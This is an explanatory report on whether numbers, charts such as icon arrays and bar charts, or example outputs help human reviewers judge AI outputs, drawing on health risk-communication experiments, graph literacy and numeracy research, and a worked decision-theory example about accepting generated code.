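# Numbers, Charts or Examples: What Helps Human Reviewers Judge AI Outputs

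## What is being compared, and what counts as a better judgement?

In human review of AI outputs, people check, rate or choose among what AI systems produce, such as images, program code, summaries or the actions of a software agent. Developers use these judgements to train models and to decide which ones to release, and organisations that buy AI systems use them to decide what to trust. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who accepts, rejects, rates or chooses among AI outputs or AI models. Whoever builds the review tool decides whether the reviewer sees a score, a chart, the output itself or some mixture before judging. Researchers in risk communication, much of which concerns how to explain medical risks to patients, have long compared numbers with charts. Experiments on people who judge AI are newer, and they borrow many of the same displays and measures.

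A reviewer at a software company might have to choose between two code generators, programs that write code from a description in plain English. The company has run both on the same test tasks, and generator A failed on 8% of them. The review tool could print the figure "8%", draw an icon array (a grid of 100 small squares with eight coloured in), or show the reviewer the code from ten of A's outputs picked at random.

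The printed figure is a summary number, meaning one number that stands for many cases or for a measured property. A benchmark score, which is a model's score on a standard set of problems, is also a summary number. The icon array is a chart, meaning a drawing of numbers. It contains the same information as the printed figure, since anyone can recover the 8% by counting the coloured squares. The reviewer can't learn from either one whether the company ran 25 tasks or 2,500, or what went wrong in the failures.

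The ten programs are examples, which are individual outputs shown as they are. (An example in the form of a picture, such as a computer image of a proposed chair, is a rendering.) The ten programs are poor evidence about the failure rate, since a random ten will contain no failures about 43% of the time, but they can be good evidence about what a failure looks like. Suppose generator B also fails on 8% of tasks. A's faulty programs crash as soon as anyone runs them, while B's run without crashing but drop the last row of a customer table. Most companies would rather have A, but they couldn't make that choice from the failure rates, because the rates are equal. A company could measure the difference by counting silent failures separately, but somebody would first have to read some failures to know that the count was worth making.

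Comparing a number with a chart changes only the form of the information, while comparing a number with examples also changes the information itself. If reviewers judge differently when they see examples instead of a number, the cause may be the format or the different information they had.

### Three review tasks

The information a reviewer needs also depends on the decision. Sometimes the reviewer has to pick the best of several outputs, such as four versions of the same program. If generator A produced all four, its failure rate cannot help the reviewer choose, because it applies equally to each. The reviewer needs the programs themselves or a separate score for each. Developers collect many such judgements as preference labels, which record the output a person preferred out of two, and train models on them.

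Choosing among models is a judgement about outputs that nobody has seen yet. The failure rate is much of what the reviewer needs to know here, and examples help by showing the kinds of failure to expect. Accepting or rejecting a single output lies in between. The failure rate gives the reviewer a starting estimate (eight in a hundred of these programs are faulty), which the reviewer should raise or lower based on anything noticed in this particular program.

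Research on health numbers divides tasks in a similar way. Making Numbers Meaningful, a large systematic review of experiments that compared ways of presenting health figures to lay people, distinguishes "point" tasks, in which a reader considers a single probability, "difference" tasks, in which the reader wants the gap between two, and "synthesis" tasks, which combine several. A reviewer who sees the 8% and accepts one program is doing something like a point task. Choosing between generators on their failure rates is closer to a difference task, and it becomes a synthesis task when the reviewer also considers price and speed. Results for one kind of task do not always hold for another. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports moderately strong evidence that people prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing a difference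 between probabilities, but no similarly consistent evidence for single probabilities.

### Graphicacy, graph literacy and numeracy

Reviewers differ in how much they can learn from any of these displays. One relevant skill is graphicacy, the ability to read and use information in graphic form. The geographers W. G. V. Balchin and Alice Coleman named it in "Graphicacy should be the fourth ace in the pack" (5 November 1965), which the teaching blog Living Geography (2025) revisits. The other three aces were literacy, numeracy and articulacy, the ability to express oneself well in speech. Balchin and Coleman had maps and photographs in mind as much as diagrams. For example, asking someone to tell which side of a hill is steeper from a map's contour lines alone would test graphicacy without any chart of data.

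Graph literacy is the part of graphicacy that concerns charts of data. Some health researchers, including Durand, Yen and colleagues in *Graph literacy matters* (2020), treat the two terms as synonyms, but the narrower sense of graph literacy is more useful for AI review. Judging a chair from a rendering requires graphicacy but hardly any graph literacy, so a person could be good at one and bad at the other.

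Researchers often measure graph literacy with the Graph Literacy Scale, a test of 13 questions at three levels of difficulty. In *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students*, students used a pie chart to work out what percentage of cancer deaths are from lung cancer. They had to see that the slice was a quarter of the pie and convert that to a percentage. This question is at the easiest level, "reading the data". The harder levels require finding relationships within the data and making inferences beyond them. *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy* gives three questions about a line graph showing the spread of an invented disease, Adeolitis: what share of people had it in 2000, when the increase was higher, and what the share will be in 2010.

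Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities. CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes objective numeracy, a person's actual skill, from subjective numeracy, the person's reported confidence in that skill. Participants in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* met a simple objective item: which is the biggest risk, 1 in 100, 1 in 1000 or 1 in 10? People who pick 1 in 1000 have probably gone by the size of the largest number on the page. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* includes a harder one, about how many times in 50 throws a five-sided die will on average show an odd number. (The answer is 30.)

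Experimenters often label people "low" or "high" by splitting the sample at its median, so "high" means only "above the middle of this group". Durand and colleagues gave a four-question version of the graph test to 436 people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health programme that covers many people on low incomes. The median score was one, so two right answers were enough to count as having higher graph literacy. Someone with that score might well have been in the lower group in another study.

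### What the experiments measure

A "better" judgement can mean several things, even when everyone has seen the same 8% figure. The table lists the outcomes that matter most for AI review and what each would look like for the two code generators.

| Outcome | What the experimenter asks or records |
|---|---|
| Gist knowledge | Which generator fails more often? |
| Verbatim knowledge | Out of 100 tasks, on how many does generator A fail? |
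| Perceived risk | How large does A's chance of failure seem, and how much does it worry you? |
| Choice | Which generator would you buy? |
| Accuracy against a yardstick | Is this program correct? (The experimenter checks the answer against hidden tests.) |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that answer? |
| Reliance | Does the reviewer follow the AI's output or advice, and when? |

Some of these outcomes divide further. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) separates identification, finding a number while the display is visible, from recall, remembering it after the display has gone. A reviewer with a dashboard open all day needs identification far more than recall. The paper also has separate outcomes for picking out the larger or smaller of several probabilities, placing a probability in a category such as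 "elevated", and calculating with it. Many of the studies reviewed did not make clear whether participants could still see the display when they answered, so the review had to merge identification with recall.

Perceived risk is also separate from knowledge. Someone can know that the figure is 8% and still feel it to be large or small, and the format can affect that feeling. In the companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) report that people perceive a chance as smaller from a full icon array than from the number. They rate the evidence for this as strong, although several of the findings behind the rating showed no difference. If the chart leaves out the unaffected icons, people perceive the same chance as larger than they do from the number.

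Hawley, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues ran the experiment that best shows how one display can improve one outcome and worsen another, reported in *The impact of the format of graphical presentation on health-related knowledge* (2008). They asked 2,412 people to imagine that they had partly clogged arteries and could take Pill A, Pill B or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of six formats, including a table of numbers, a pie chart and an icon array. They tested verbatim knowledge with four questions, such as how many of 100 people on Pill B would need bypass surgery, and counted it as adequate if a person got at least three right to within two points. They tested gist knowledge by asking which pill carried less risk of surgery and which carried more risk of nausea, and required both answers to be right.

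| Format | Adequate verbatim knowledge | Adequate gist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | 67% | 57% |
| Pie chart | 18% | 68% |

A likely reason is that the reader of a table only has to find and copy a number, whereas the reader of a pie must judge an angle and convert it into a count. Seeing which of two slices is bigger requires no conversion. Tables' 49-point lead in verbatim knowledge is much larger than pies' 11-point lead in gist, so tables look like the better choice for anybody who needs both. Pies would still be better for a reviewer who only had to say which generator fails more often.

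Pill B was medically superior, and 73% of participants chose it. People with adequate gist knowledge or adequate verbatim knowledge were more likely to choose it, but Hawley and colleagues found no format that was significantly associated with the better choice. If they had measured only choice, they would have concluded that the format made no difference.

A format can also sway people more while making them worse at the arithmetic. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker give relative differences as an example. "Generator B halves the failure rate" states a relative difference, while "generator B lowers the failure rate from 8% to 4%" gives the absolute probabilities. In the health experiments, the relative form had more effect on how effective a treatment seemed and on what people intended to do, but people calculated more accurately from the absolute form.

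Liking a display is weak evidence of understanding it, so asking reviewers which one they prefer does not settle which is better. CDC summarises a Dutch study by van Weert and colleagues (2021) in which pie charts and clock-shaped charts were among the favourites but also among the worst understood, while tables were understood best. In a study by Hamstra and colleagues (2015) of 420 men reading about prostate cancer, an icon array with figures for both affected and unaffected patients produced the highest knowledge, but icon arrays were the least popular format. Preference did match comprehension among the Medicaid enrollees whom Durand and colleagues surveyed.

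### The yardstick

Anyone can look up the answers to gist and verbatim questions in the display. Most of a reviewer's decisions can't be checked that way, so the experimenter needs a standard for deciding which ones were right. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that to decide whether people reason badly, experimenters should compare their decisions with the best decision anyone could have made from the same information, rather than with what turned out to be true. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts a program that turns out to be faulty may still have made the best decision the information allowed.

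They define that decision formally. There is a state of the world θ, unknown when the reviewer decides (the program is sound or faulty). The reviewer sees a signal v, such as a score or a warning, and takes an action a. A joint distribution π(v, θ) gives the probability of each combination of signal and state, and a scoring rule S(a, θ) gives the points for each action in each state. An ideally rational reviewer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state is, given the signal,

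q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′), with the sum running over all possible states θ′,

and then takes the action with the highest expected score under q.

For example, suppose a reviewer of generator A's programs loses 10 points for accepting a faulty program, 1 point for rejecting a sound one, and nothing for a correct decision. A reviewer who knows only the 8% failure rate expects to lose 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points by accepting and 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 by rejecting, and so should accept. That remains the right decision even if the program later fails. Suppose the reviewer also has an automatic checker that raises a warning on half of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 programs, 80 are faulty, and 40 of those trigger a warning; 920 are sound, and 46 of those trigger one. A program with a warning therefore has a 40 in 86 chance of being faulty, or about 47%. The reviewer would lose 4.7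 points on average by accepting it and about 0.5 by rejecting it, and so should reject it.

The answer depends on the penalties for mistakes. If accepting a faulty program loses 20 points instead of 10, a reviewer who knows only the 8% figure should reject everything. Participants who aren't told the penalties will each guess differently, and the experimenter then can't tell whether a poor decision came from bad reasoning or from a reasonable guess about the penalties. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI help. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision.

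Researchers also disagree on what good reliance is. Some define it as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. Others look at whether people rate their trust higher when the model is correct, or whether they bet on the better of the human and the AI for a future task. A reviewer could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The first is the most demanding, because it counts every acceptance of a faulty program as a failure, even when nothing on the screen could have revealed the fault.

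Despite the criticism, the other 29 studies can still help in choosing a display. If reviewers with an icon array catch more faulty programs than reviewers with a percentage, without rejecting more sound ones, a company has some reason to use the icon array, even if neither group reasoned ideally. Judgements are harder to score when there is no hidden fact to check them against. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but no comparable fact settles which of two chairs is more attractive. To score a reviewer's choice of chair, an experimenter has to use a substitute, such as the verdict of professional designers or the majority view of other raters, and the two may favour different chairs.

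## Do people understand a risk better from a chart than from a number?

The usual argument for showing a risk in a chart starts from denominator neglect, the common mistake of judging a ratio mostly by its top number. Suppose generator A failed on 24 of 300 test tasks and generator B failed on 10 of 100. A reviewer who compares 24 with 10 will think A is worse, but A's failure rate is 8% and B's is 10%. A has more failures only because it was given three times as many tasks.

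This mistake is harder to make with an icon array, which also shows the successes. If the company draws 100 squares for each generator, A has eight coloured squares and 92 grey ones, and B has ten coloured and 90 grey. Because both grids have 100 squares, comparing the coloured ones gives the right answer. A chart that showed only the failures, with a row of 24 coloured squares above a row of ten, would invite the same mistake. Risk researchers call the full grid a part-to-whole display and the row of failures a numerator-only display.

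The few existing experiments fit this account. In one that Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible, people remembered a probability better from a part-to-whole icon array than from a numerator-only one. Stone and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, found that adding numerator-only icons to a printed rate made people worse at answering questions about it. They also asked people to rank events from least to most common. People did best when the rates shared a denominator and poorly when they didn't, and numerator-only icons did not help.

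All of these experiments used rates with a visible denominator, such as "24 in 300". Percentages all share a denominator of 100, so a reviewer comparing "8%" and "10%" has no denominator to neglect. Denominator neglect is therefore a good reason to avoid raw counts and pictures that show only the numerator, but a much weaker reason to replace a percentage with an icon array.

### The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews

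*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 findings from 316 papers, based on the Making Numbers Meaningful project's search of seven databases and four journals. A "finding" is one comparison of two formats on one task and one outcome. An experiment that compared three formats (percentages, icon arrays and bar charts) on three outcomes (recall, picking the best treatment and choice) would count as nine findings, because three formats make three pairs. The project left out studies of professional audiences, so its results apply most directly to reviewers without special training.

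Two experts gave each finding a credibility score from 1 to 10, based on things like the sample size, the statistics and whether the two displays were really comparable. They called 7 or more high and 4.5 to 6.5 moderate, and they set aside anything lower. They then graded the evidence for each conclusion:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least two findings, one or more of them highly credible, nearly all pointing the same way |
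| Moderate | At least two moderately credible findings that nearly all agree, or a more credible group that agrees less well |
| Weak | A single highly credible finding, or several moderate ones of which only a small majority show an effect |
| Insufficient | Findings that conflict, or too few credible ones |

These grades depend on how many findings are significant and in which direction, not on how large the effects are. "Strong" means that two formats very probably differ, but the difference could still be too small for a reviewer to notice. "Insufficient" often means that good experiments have produced conflicting results.

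The evidence is insufficient to say whether people read a single probability better from a chart or a number. Ancker and colleagues found eleven comparisons of how well people could find or remember a figure, with conflicting results. Tait and colleagues ran two similar experiments on how well parents understood the risks of medical research, and icon arrays did better than a table of rates in one and worse in the other. The experiments by Hawley and colleagues and by van Weert and colleagues, described earlier, both favoured tables. Adding a part-to-whole icon array to a number does not reliably help either. Of five findings, two showed an improvement, two showed no difference and one showed worse recall.

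Charts work somewhat better than numbers when the reader has to pick out the larger or smaller of several probabilities. There is weak evidence that adding a part-to-whole icon array to the numbers helps. For calculations, such as converting a percentage into a count, Ancker and colleagues report that people did better with bar charts labelled with the numbers than with either the bars or the numbers alone. How a number is written can also matter. In a large experiment by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and recall fell with each added decimal place, up to three. A model's leaderboard score is therefore probably harder to remember as 91.374% than as 91%.

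*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) examined 53 findings from 35 studies on comparing two probabilities and rated the evidence as strong in only two cases, both involving calculation. People work out a difference more easily from "25 in 100 falls to 5 in 100" than from "25% falls to 5%" or "1 in 4 falls to 1 in 20". They also work it out more accurately when icon arrays or bar charts accompany the numbers. All three experiments behind the chart result come from one research team, so independent replication would be valuable. The benefit of charts may also be limited to people with high graph literacy.

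Neither result matters much if the designer does the subtraction, as Benda and colleagues recommend. A review tool can print "B fails on two more tasks in every 100 than A". Benda and colleagues found three comparisons of numbers with charts for the more basic task of finding or remembering a difference, and the results conflict. They also found weak evidence that percentages are easier than rates for answering questions about a difference, which is the reverse of the result for calculation.

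The International Patient Decision Aid Standards are official guidelines for leaflets and tools that help patients choose between treatments. Their 2021 papers on presenting probabilities, including *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, made 35 recommendations. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared each recommendation with the project's findings and found no evidence that contradicted any of them. Both groups agree that no single format is best for every situation.

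The review finds strong evidence for using part-to-whole charts and consistent denominators, and for avoiding verbal terms such as "rare", the "1 in X" format and relative risks. It finds weaker evidence for putting an estimate in context and for adding labels that say whether a number is good or bad. Much of the strong evidence concerns how to stop a risk from seeming larger than it is. That is a good reason to prefer an icon array to a picture that shows only the numerator, but it does not show that people understand an icon array better than a plain number.

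### Six medications, drawn or printed

Reviewers who choose between models usually have to combine several figures for each one, such as its failure rate and its cost. Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023) studied this kind of choice in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* by asking 665 people in the United States to imagine having multiple sclerosis and to choose among six invented medications.

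| Medication | People who benefit, out of 100 | People with side effects, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (superior) | 67 | 31 |
| 2 | 67 | 37 |
| 3 | 63 | 34 |
| 4 (superior) | 46 | 21 |
| 5 | 41 | 21 |
| 6 | 43 | 25 |

Medication 1 is better than 2 and 3 whatever the patient values, because it helps at least as many people and harms fewer. Medication 4 is better than 5 and 6 for the same reason. The choice between 1 and 4 depends on the patient's preferences, since 1 helps more people but also harms more. Tiede and Gaissmaier therefore counted either one as correct, which let them judge decisions without assuming how much patients mind side effects.

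The study compared three formats: printed figures such as "67 out of 100", icon arrays, and a mix with three medications in figures and three in icon arrays. Within each format, some participants had no time limit and others had 30 seconds for the choice and 15 or 25 seconds for each of eight knowledge questions. These limits had been enough for about half the people in a pilot study. The information stayed on the screen throughout, so nobody had to remember it.

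Without a time limit, icon arrays had no advantage. People chose a superior medication about equally often with either format, but with icon arrays they took longer and scored about 9 percentage points lower on knowledge. They may have taken longer because the pictures interested them or because the pictures were harder to read. A time limit widened the knowledge gap by about another 15 points, which suggests that icon arrays took more effort. If interest alone explained the extra time, the limit should have hurt both formats equally.

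The time limit did not hurt decisions significantly more with icon arrays than with numbers. Tiede and Gaissmaier had not registered this comparison in advance, so it deserves less confidence than their planned tests. The extra effort with icon arrays was no greater on questions that asked for a typed number, which forces the reader to count, than on questions that asked which medication had the most benefits or side effects. The need to count therefore does not seem to be the only reason icon arrays did badly.

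Icon arrays may have done worse here than in many earlier studies because there were so many of them. One screen showed twelve arrays, one for each of two outcomes for six medications, with 1,200 icons in total. Tiede and Gaissmaier point out that most earlier experiments showed a single array, and that others with several arrays also found no benefit over numbers. A page of icon arrays comparing six AI models on two measures would look much like that screen.

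People made the worst decisions when the formats were mixed. The odds of choosing a superior medication were about five times as high when all six were shown as numbers as when half were shown as icon arrays, and about four times as high when all six were shown as icon arrays. With mixed formats, people also favoured the medications shown as icon arrays, choosing one with a probability of 64.9%, compared with 50% for an even split, after allowing for whether the choice was correct. Tiede and Gaissmaier had predicted this preference because earlier research had found that people look more at graphics and tend to choose what they look at more. They did not track eye movements, so that explanation remains a guess.

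A seventh group saw the mixed display but first had to read the icon arrays and type the matching figures into boxes beside them. They got 91% of the figures right on average, and their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who had seen a single format. So most people can translate an icon array into numbers, but they don't seem to do it unless someone asks. The typed figures stayed on the screen, so the improvement could have come from doing the translation or just from having comparable figures for all six medications. Either way, a company comparing AI models could avoid the problem by using the same format for every model. If one supplier provides a chart and another only a table, the company should convert one to match the other before reviewers see either.

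### Icon arrays against bar charts

Tiede and Gaissmaier compared icon arrays with numbers. *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (Kandel, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared icon arrays with bar charts and tested estimation and choice separately. In the first experiment, 341 people saw pairs of values between 0 and 100 for two seconds and then estimated the difference. The charts had tick marks, but the only printed value was "100" at the top, so people had to judge by eye.

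Kandel and colleagues also varied the layout. People saw either two charts side by side, one chart with the difference highlighted in yellow, or two charts side by side with the difference highlighted. The table gives the average size of people's errors, in points on the 0–100 scale. The first two rows combine both side-by-side layouts, and the last two combine both highlighted layouts.

| Task | True difference | Icon arrays | Bar charts |
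|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two values | 20 to 80 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Compare two values | Under 20 or over 80 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Estimate the highlighted difference | 20 to 80 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Estimate the highlighted difference | Under 20 or over 80 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Icon arrays did best every time, though only by half a point in the first row. People gave exactly correct answers especially often when the difference was very small or very large, probably because they can count a few icons, or a few empty places, at a glance. The layout mattered about as much as the chart. People who saw two plain charts side by side underestimated medium-sized differences by about two points, and highlighting the difference removed most of that error.

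In the second experiment, 166 people chose between two cancer drugs instead of making estimates. In each of 50 trials, they had three seconds to look at survival rates before and after treatment with each drug. The two displays always differed in chart type, layout or both. When people chose the better drug, no chart type or layout stood out. But among people who scored well on a short test of numeracy and graph literacy, 61% of wrong choices were for a drug shown in bars. When the drugs were equally good, this group chose the one shown in bars 55% of the time.

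More accurate estimates therefore didn't always lead to better decisions. People read icon arrays more accurately than bars, but when it was hard to tell which drug was better, they more often chose the one shown with bars. Similarly, when people with lower scores chose wrongly, they tended to choose drugs shown in the plain side-by-side layout, even though that layout had made differences look smaller in the first experiment. Kandel and colleagues suggest that solid bars may make an effect look bigger than separate icons do, but they didn't test this directly.

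Kandel and colleagues conclude that icon arrays support both accurate estimates and good decisions, which is more than their second experiment supports. No participant chose between two drugs presented with the same chart type and layout, so the experiment can't show whether people would choose better if every drug came in icon arrays. It does show that a difference in display can sway people when the choice is close. This agrees with Tiede and Gaissmaier's result for drawn and printed medications and leads to the same advice about using one format throughout.

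Icon arrays were slow and effortful in one study and more accurate after a two-second glance in the other, but the studies compared them with different formats. A reader can take "67 out of 100" straight from a printed figure but has to estimate the value of an unlabelled bar. Most dashboards print a value on or beside each bar, so readers don't need to judge its height. The advantage of icon arrays over bars could easily disappear in such a dashboard. Kandel and colleagues didn't test this, because they had no group with labelled bars or plain numbers.

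### Scattered icons

An icon array can also mislead because of how its icons are arranged. Designers usually group the coloured icons together, but they can scatter them across the grid instead. In 2022, researchers tested both arrangements in a game with students at a Californian university. On each turn, the player could pass or try to defuse a bomb. Success earned 10 points, and an explosion lost points. The chance of an explosion ranged from 5% to 25%, and the researchers set the loss so that an attempt was worth +5, 0 or −5 points on average. At a 20% chance, for example, an attempt breaks even if an explosion loses 40 points, because 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40.

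The first experiment had 88 players and compared percentages with scattered icons. The second had 113 players and added grouped icons. The format made no significant difference to the points players earned in either experiment, and icon arrays did not help players tell good bets from bad ones. But in the second experiment, players who saw scattered icons took fewer risks than those who saw percentages or grouped icons, especially when the chance of an explosion was high.

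In a third experiment, designed to find the reason, 218 students saw grouped or scattered arrays of icons, described as red and blue jelly beans, for 1.2 seconds. They gave higher estimates of the share of red beans when the icons were scattered, and the gap between scattered and grouped estimates grew as the true share rose from 5% to 25%. The reason may be that items look more numerous when spread over a wide area than when clustered, as research on how people judge quantity has found.

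The extra caution helped players when the bet was bad, but they lost points by being cautious when it was good. A reviewer of AI outputs could have the same problem. In the earlier example, the reviewer loses 10 points for accepting a faulty program and 1 point for rejecting a sound one. The reviewer should therefore accept programs when the failure rate p satisfies 10p < 1 − p, or p < 1/11 (about 9.1%). If scattered icons made an 8% failure rate look like 10%, the reviewer would reject programs that were worth accepting.

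A grid that shows test results in the order the tests ran is in effect a scattered icon array. Sorting the failures into one corner would avoid the problem and make comparisons easier. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that people pick out the highest or lowest probability better from grouped icons than from scattered ones.

### Moving and adjustable charts

Designers can also animate a chart or let the reader adjust it. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) argue in a commentary that there is insufficient evidence for using such charts to communicate probability, and the experiments in the main review support this. One highly credible experiment added several kinds of movement and personalisation to icon arrays, including a figure that stood for the reader, and found no differences in recall. In another, by Fraenkel and colleagues, people remembered a risk better from a printed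 rate with an ordinary icon array than from an animated slide show of affected and unaffected people or a spinner they could turn.

The results for comparing risks are also discouraging. Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were better at choosing the treatment with the lowest risk when they saw static icon arrays with printed rates than when they saw a chart that invited them to draw the risk themselves. Animated icon arrays did not help people pick out the larger of two probabilities, and some versions made them worse at it. A smaller experiment by Housten and colleagues used animation to draw attention to groups of patients or to stress the role of chance. It found no difference in knowledge, but it had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit.

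These charts have little in common, so the failure of one is weak evidence that another will fail. The spinner may have done badly because nobody had seen one before. The experiments also did not test the controls an AI review tool would most likely offer, such as a filter that shows only failures on one type of task. A filter gives the reviewer new information, while a spinner presents the same probability in a more elaborate way.

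## Do skill and expertise change which display works?

When an experiment finds no average difference between a chart and a number, opposite effects may have cancelled out. If half the participants understand more from the chart and half understand more from the number, the averages will be about equal. A company that looked only at the averages would conclude that the display doesn't matter, when it could do better by giving each reviewer the display that suits them.

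### Graph literacy

Gaissmaier, Wegwarth and colleagues (2012), in *Numbers Can Be Worth a Thousand Pictures*, looked for such a split among 275 people in Germany. Each received a printed sheet that either compared three painkillers with a placebo or gave the risks of dying from several diseases for smokers, former smokers and nonsmokers. Some sheets used only numbers, such as "4 out of 10", and the others used graphics, ranging from plain shapes to icon arrays made of photographs. Participants answered gist questions, such as which medication had the fewest side effects, and verbatim questions, some of which required them to work out a percentage change. They answered first with the sheet in front of them and then from memory about half an hour later. Two weeks after that, 215 of them took the memory test again.

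People with high graph literacy understood and remembered more from graphics, while people with low graph literacy did better with numbers. The style of the graphics made no difference, so photographs worked no better than plain shapes.

The half of the sample classed as having low graph literacy averaged 75% on the graph literacy test, slightly more than the 72% scored by a national sample of Germans, so its members were ordinary chart readers. The comparison also depends on few people, because only about 40 participants saw numbers alone. Among them, those with high graph literacy scored lower than those with low graph literacy. Nobody has a good explanation for why skill with charts would make someone worse at reading numbers, and the difference could be due to chance.

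The participants also rated their sheets. Those with high graph literacy found the information more accessible in graphics, and those with low graph literacy found it more accessible in numbers, so each group had some sense of which format it understood better. But both groups found graphics more attractive. Gaissmaier and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether people who were free to choose would pick the format they found easier or the one that looked better.

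### Adding a chart to the figures

A review tool can show a chart alongside the numbers. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Graph Literacy*, tested this combination on a problem that can lead people to ignore group sizes, an error called denominator neglect. In one version, 80 of 800 untreated patients died of a heart attack, compared with 2 of 100 patients who took a new drug. The drug reduces the risk of death from 10% to 2%, which is an 80% reduction. Someone who compares only the number of deaths would calculate a 97.5% reduction. All 168 participants saw the numbers, and half of them also saw icon arrays.

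*Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) reports the results of this experiment alongside those of an earlier one, which used a similar problem with national samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. The earlier experiment divided people by numeracy instead of graph literacy. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

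| Group | Correct with figures only | Correct with figures and icon arrays | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low graph literacy | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| High graph literacy | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Low numeracy | 26% | 58% | 43% |
| High numeracy | 74% | 85% | 42% |

Icon arrays improved accuracy by far more percentage points among people with low numeracy than among people with high numeracy, mostly because people with low numeracy had more mistakes to correct. In both groups, the icon arrays removed a little over two fifths of the wrong answers. Their effect depended more on graph literacy. They removed almost three quarters of the wrong answers in one graph literacy group and less than a third in the other.

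People with low numeracy therefore have the most to gain from a chart, but some of them will lack the skill to read it. Numeracy and chart-reading skill are only moderately related (the correlation was 0.40 in the German painkiller and smoking experiment), so many people have one skill without the other.

Even people with low graph literacy did better when they had icon arrays as well as numbers. Gaissmaier and colleagues found that such people did worse when a graphic replaced the numbers, so it is safer for a designer to add a graphic than to substitute one. The first result comes from a problem with unequal group sizes, though, where an icon array should help most. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews found that adding an icon array to a number does not reliably help on simpler tasks.

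Language proficiency can matter in the same way as numeracy. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe an experiment with 96 Polish immigrants to the United Kingdom, who received the problem in either Polish or English. Icon arrays improved accuracy more for participants who received the English text, perhaps because they skipped the text and relied on the picture. A company whose reviewers work in a second language has a reason to add icon arrays even if they are good at arithmetic.

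### Letting people choose

If people knew which format they understood better, a company could let reviewers choose in its review tool. *The Lure of Beauty* (Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero, 2023) tested whether people know this, using the painkiller information again with 160 students at the University of Granada. Half received either numbers or a chart at random. The other half saw a short example of each and chose one. All the students answered questions with the sheet in front of them and again from memory after a two-hour break.

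Of the 80 students who could choose, 50 (62.5%) took the chart. Their average graph literacy score was 82%, compared with 83% for those who took the figures, and their numeracy was also about the same. Yet skill did affect how much students learned from each format:

| Graph literacy | Average knowledge score with figures | Average knowledge score with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% | 67% |
| High | 70% | 77% |

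The difference was statistically reliable in the top row but not in the bottom row. Together with the earlier German results, this makes the advantage of numbers for weaker chart readers the better-supported half of the pattern.

Students who chose their format scored 71.7% on average, and students who received one at random scored 70.8%. Those who chose did about five points better on verbatim questions and no better on gist questions, but the verbatim result largely disappeared when the researchers analysed numeracy differently.

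Based on the averages in the table, if every student with low graph literacy had received figures and every student with high graph literacy had received the chart, the average score would have been roughly 77%, six points higher than with random assignment. That is about the smallest difference the experiment had a good chance of detecting, so the lack of an overall improvement is, on its own, fairly weak evidence against a switch. The skill scores are better evidence, because they show that students who would have learned more from figures were no more likely to ask for them.

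Students who had chosen a chart also rated the information as more accessible than did students who had received the chart at random (3.57 against 3.13 out of 5), but they knew no more (68.9% against 69.6%).

The experiment gives better evidence that the students' choices did not depend on skill than that they depended on beauty. The paper's title attributes the choices to beauty, and students who had chosen their format did rate it as more attractive. But they gave those ratings after choosing, and people tend to like an option more once they have picked it.

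The sample also limits how widely the result applies. The participants were university students who scored 81% on the graph literacy test, compared with about 72% for national samples in Germany and the United States. People with a wider range of skill might gain more from choosing well, and those who struggle with charts might know to avoid them. The students also had nothing at stake and chose after a brief look. A reviewer who uses the same dashboard for months could learn which display leads to fewer mistakes, provided that someone points out the mistakes.

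Gaissmaier and colleagues studied people's choice of format because testing patients before a medical consultation would be slow and awkward. That objection to testing is weaker for a company with a permanent team of reviewers. The full graph literacy test took Germans about nine minutes on average, and a company could instead ask each reviewer a few questions with known answers in both formats. It might need neither if it prints the figures on the chart. *The Lure of Beauty* makes a similar recommendation, to add numbers and a short description to charts so that people with low graph literacy can follow them too.

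### Professionals and parents

*How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 771 parents and expectant parents in the United Kingdom and 87 professionals, most of them midwives and doctors. Each person answered questions about risks shown in one of seven formats, including icon arrays of 10 or 100 people, bar charts, pie charts and words, then saw all seven and picked a favourite.

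| | Professionals | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all four numeracy questions correctly | 75% | 70% |
| Preferred the 100-person icon array | 45% | 35% |
| Ranked the 100-person icon array easiest to understand | 48% | 40% |

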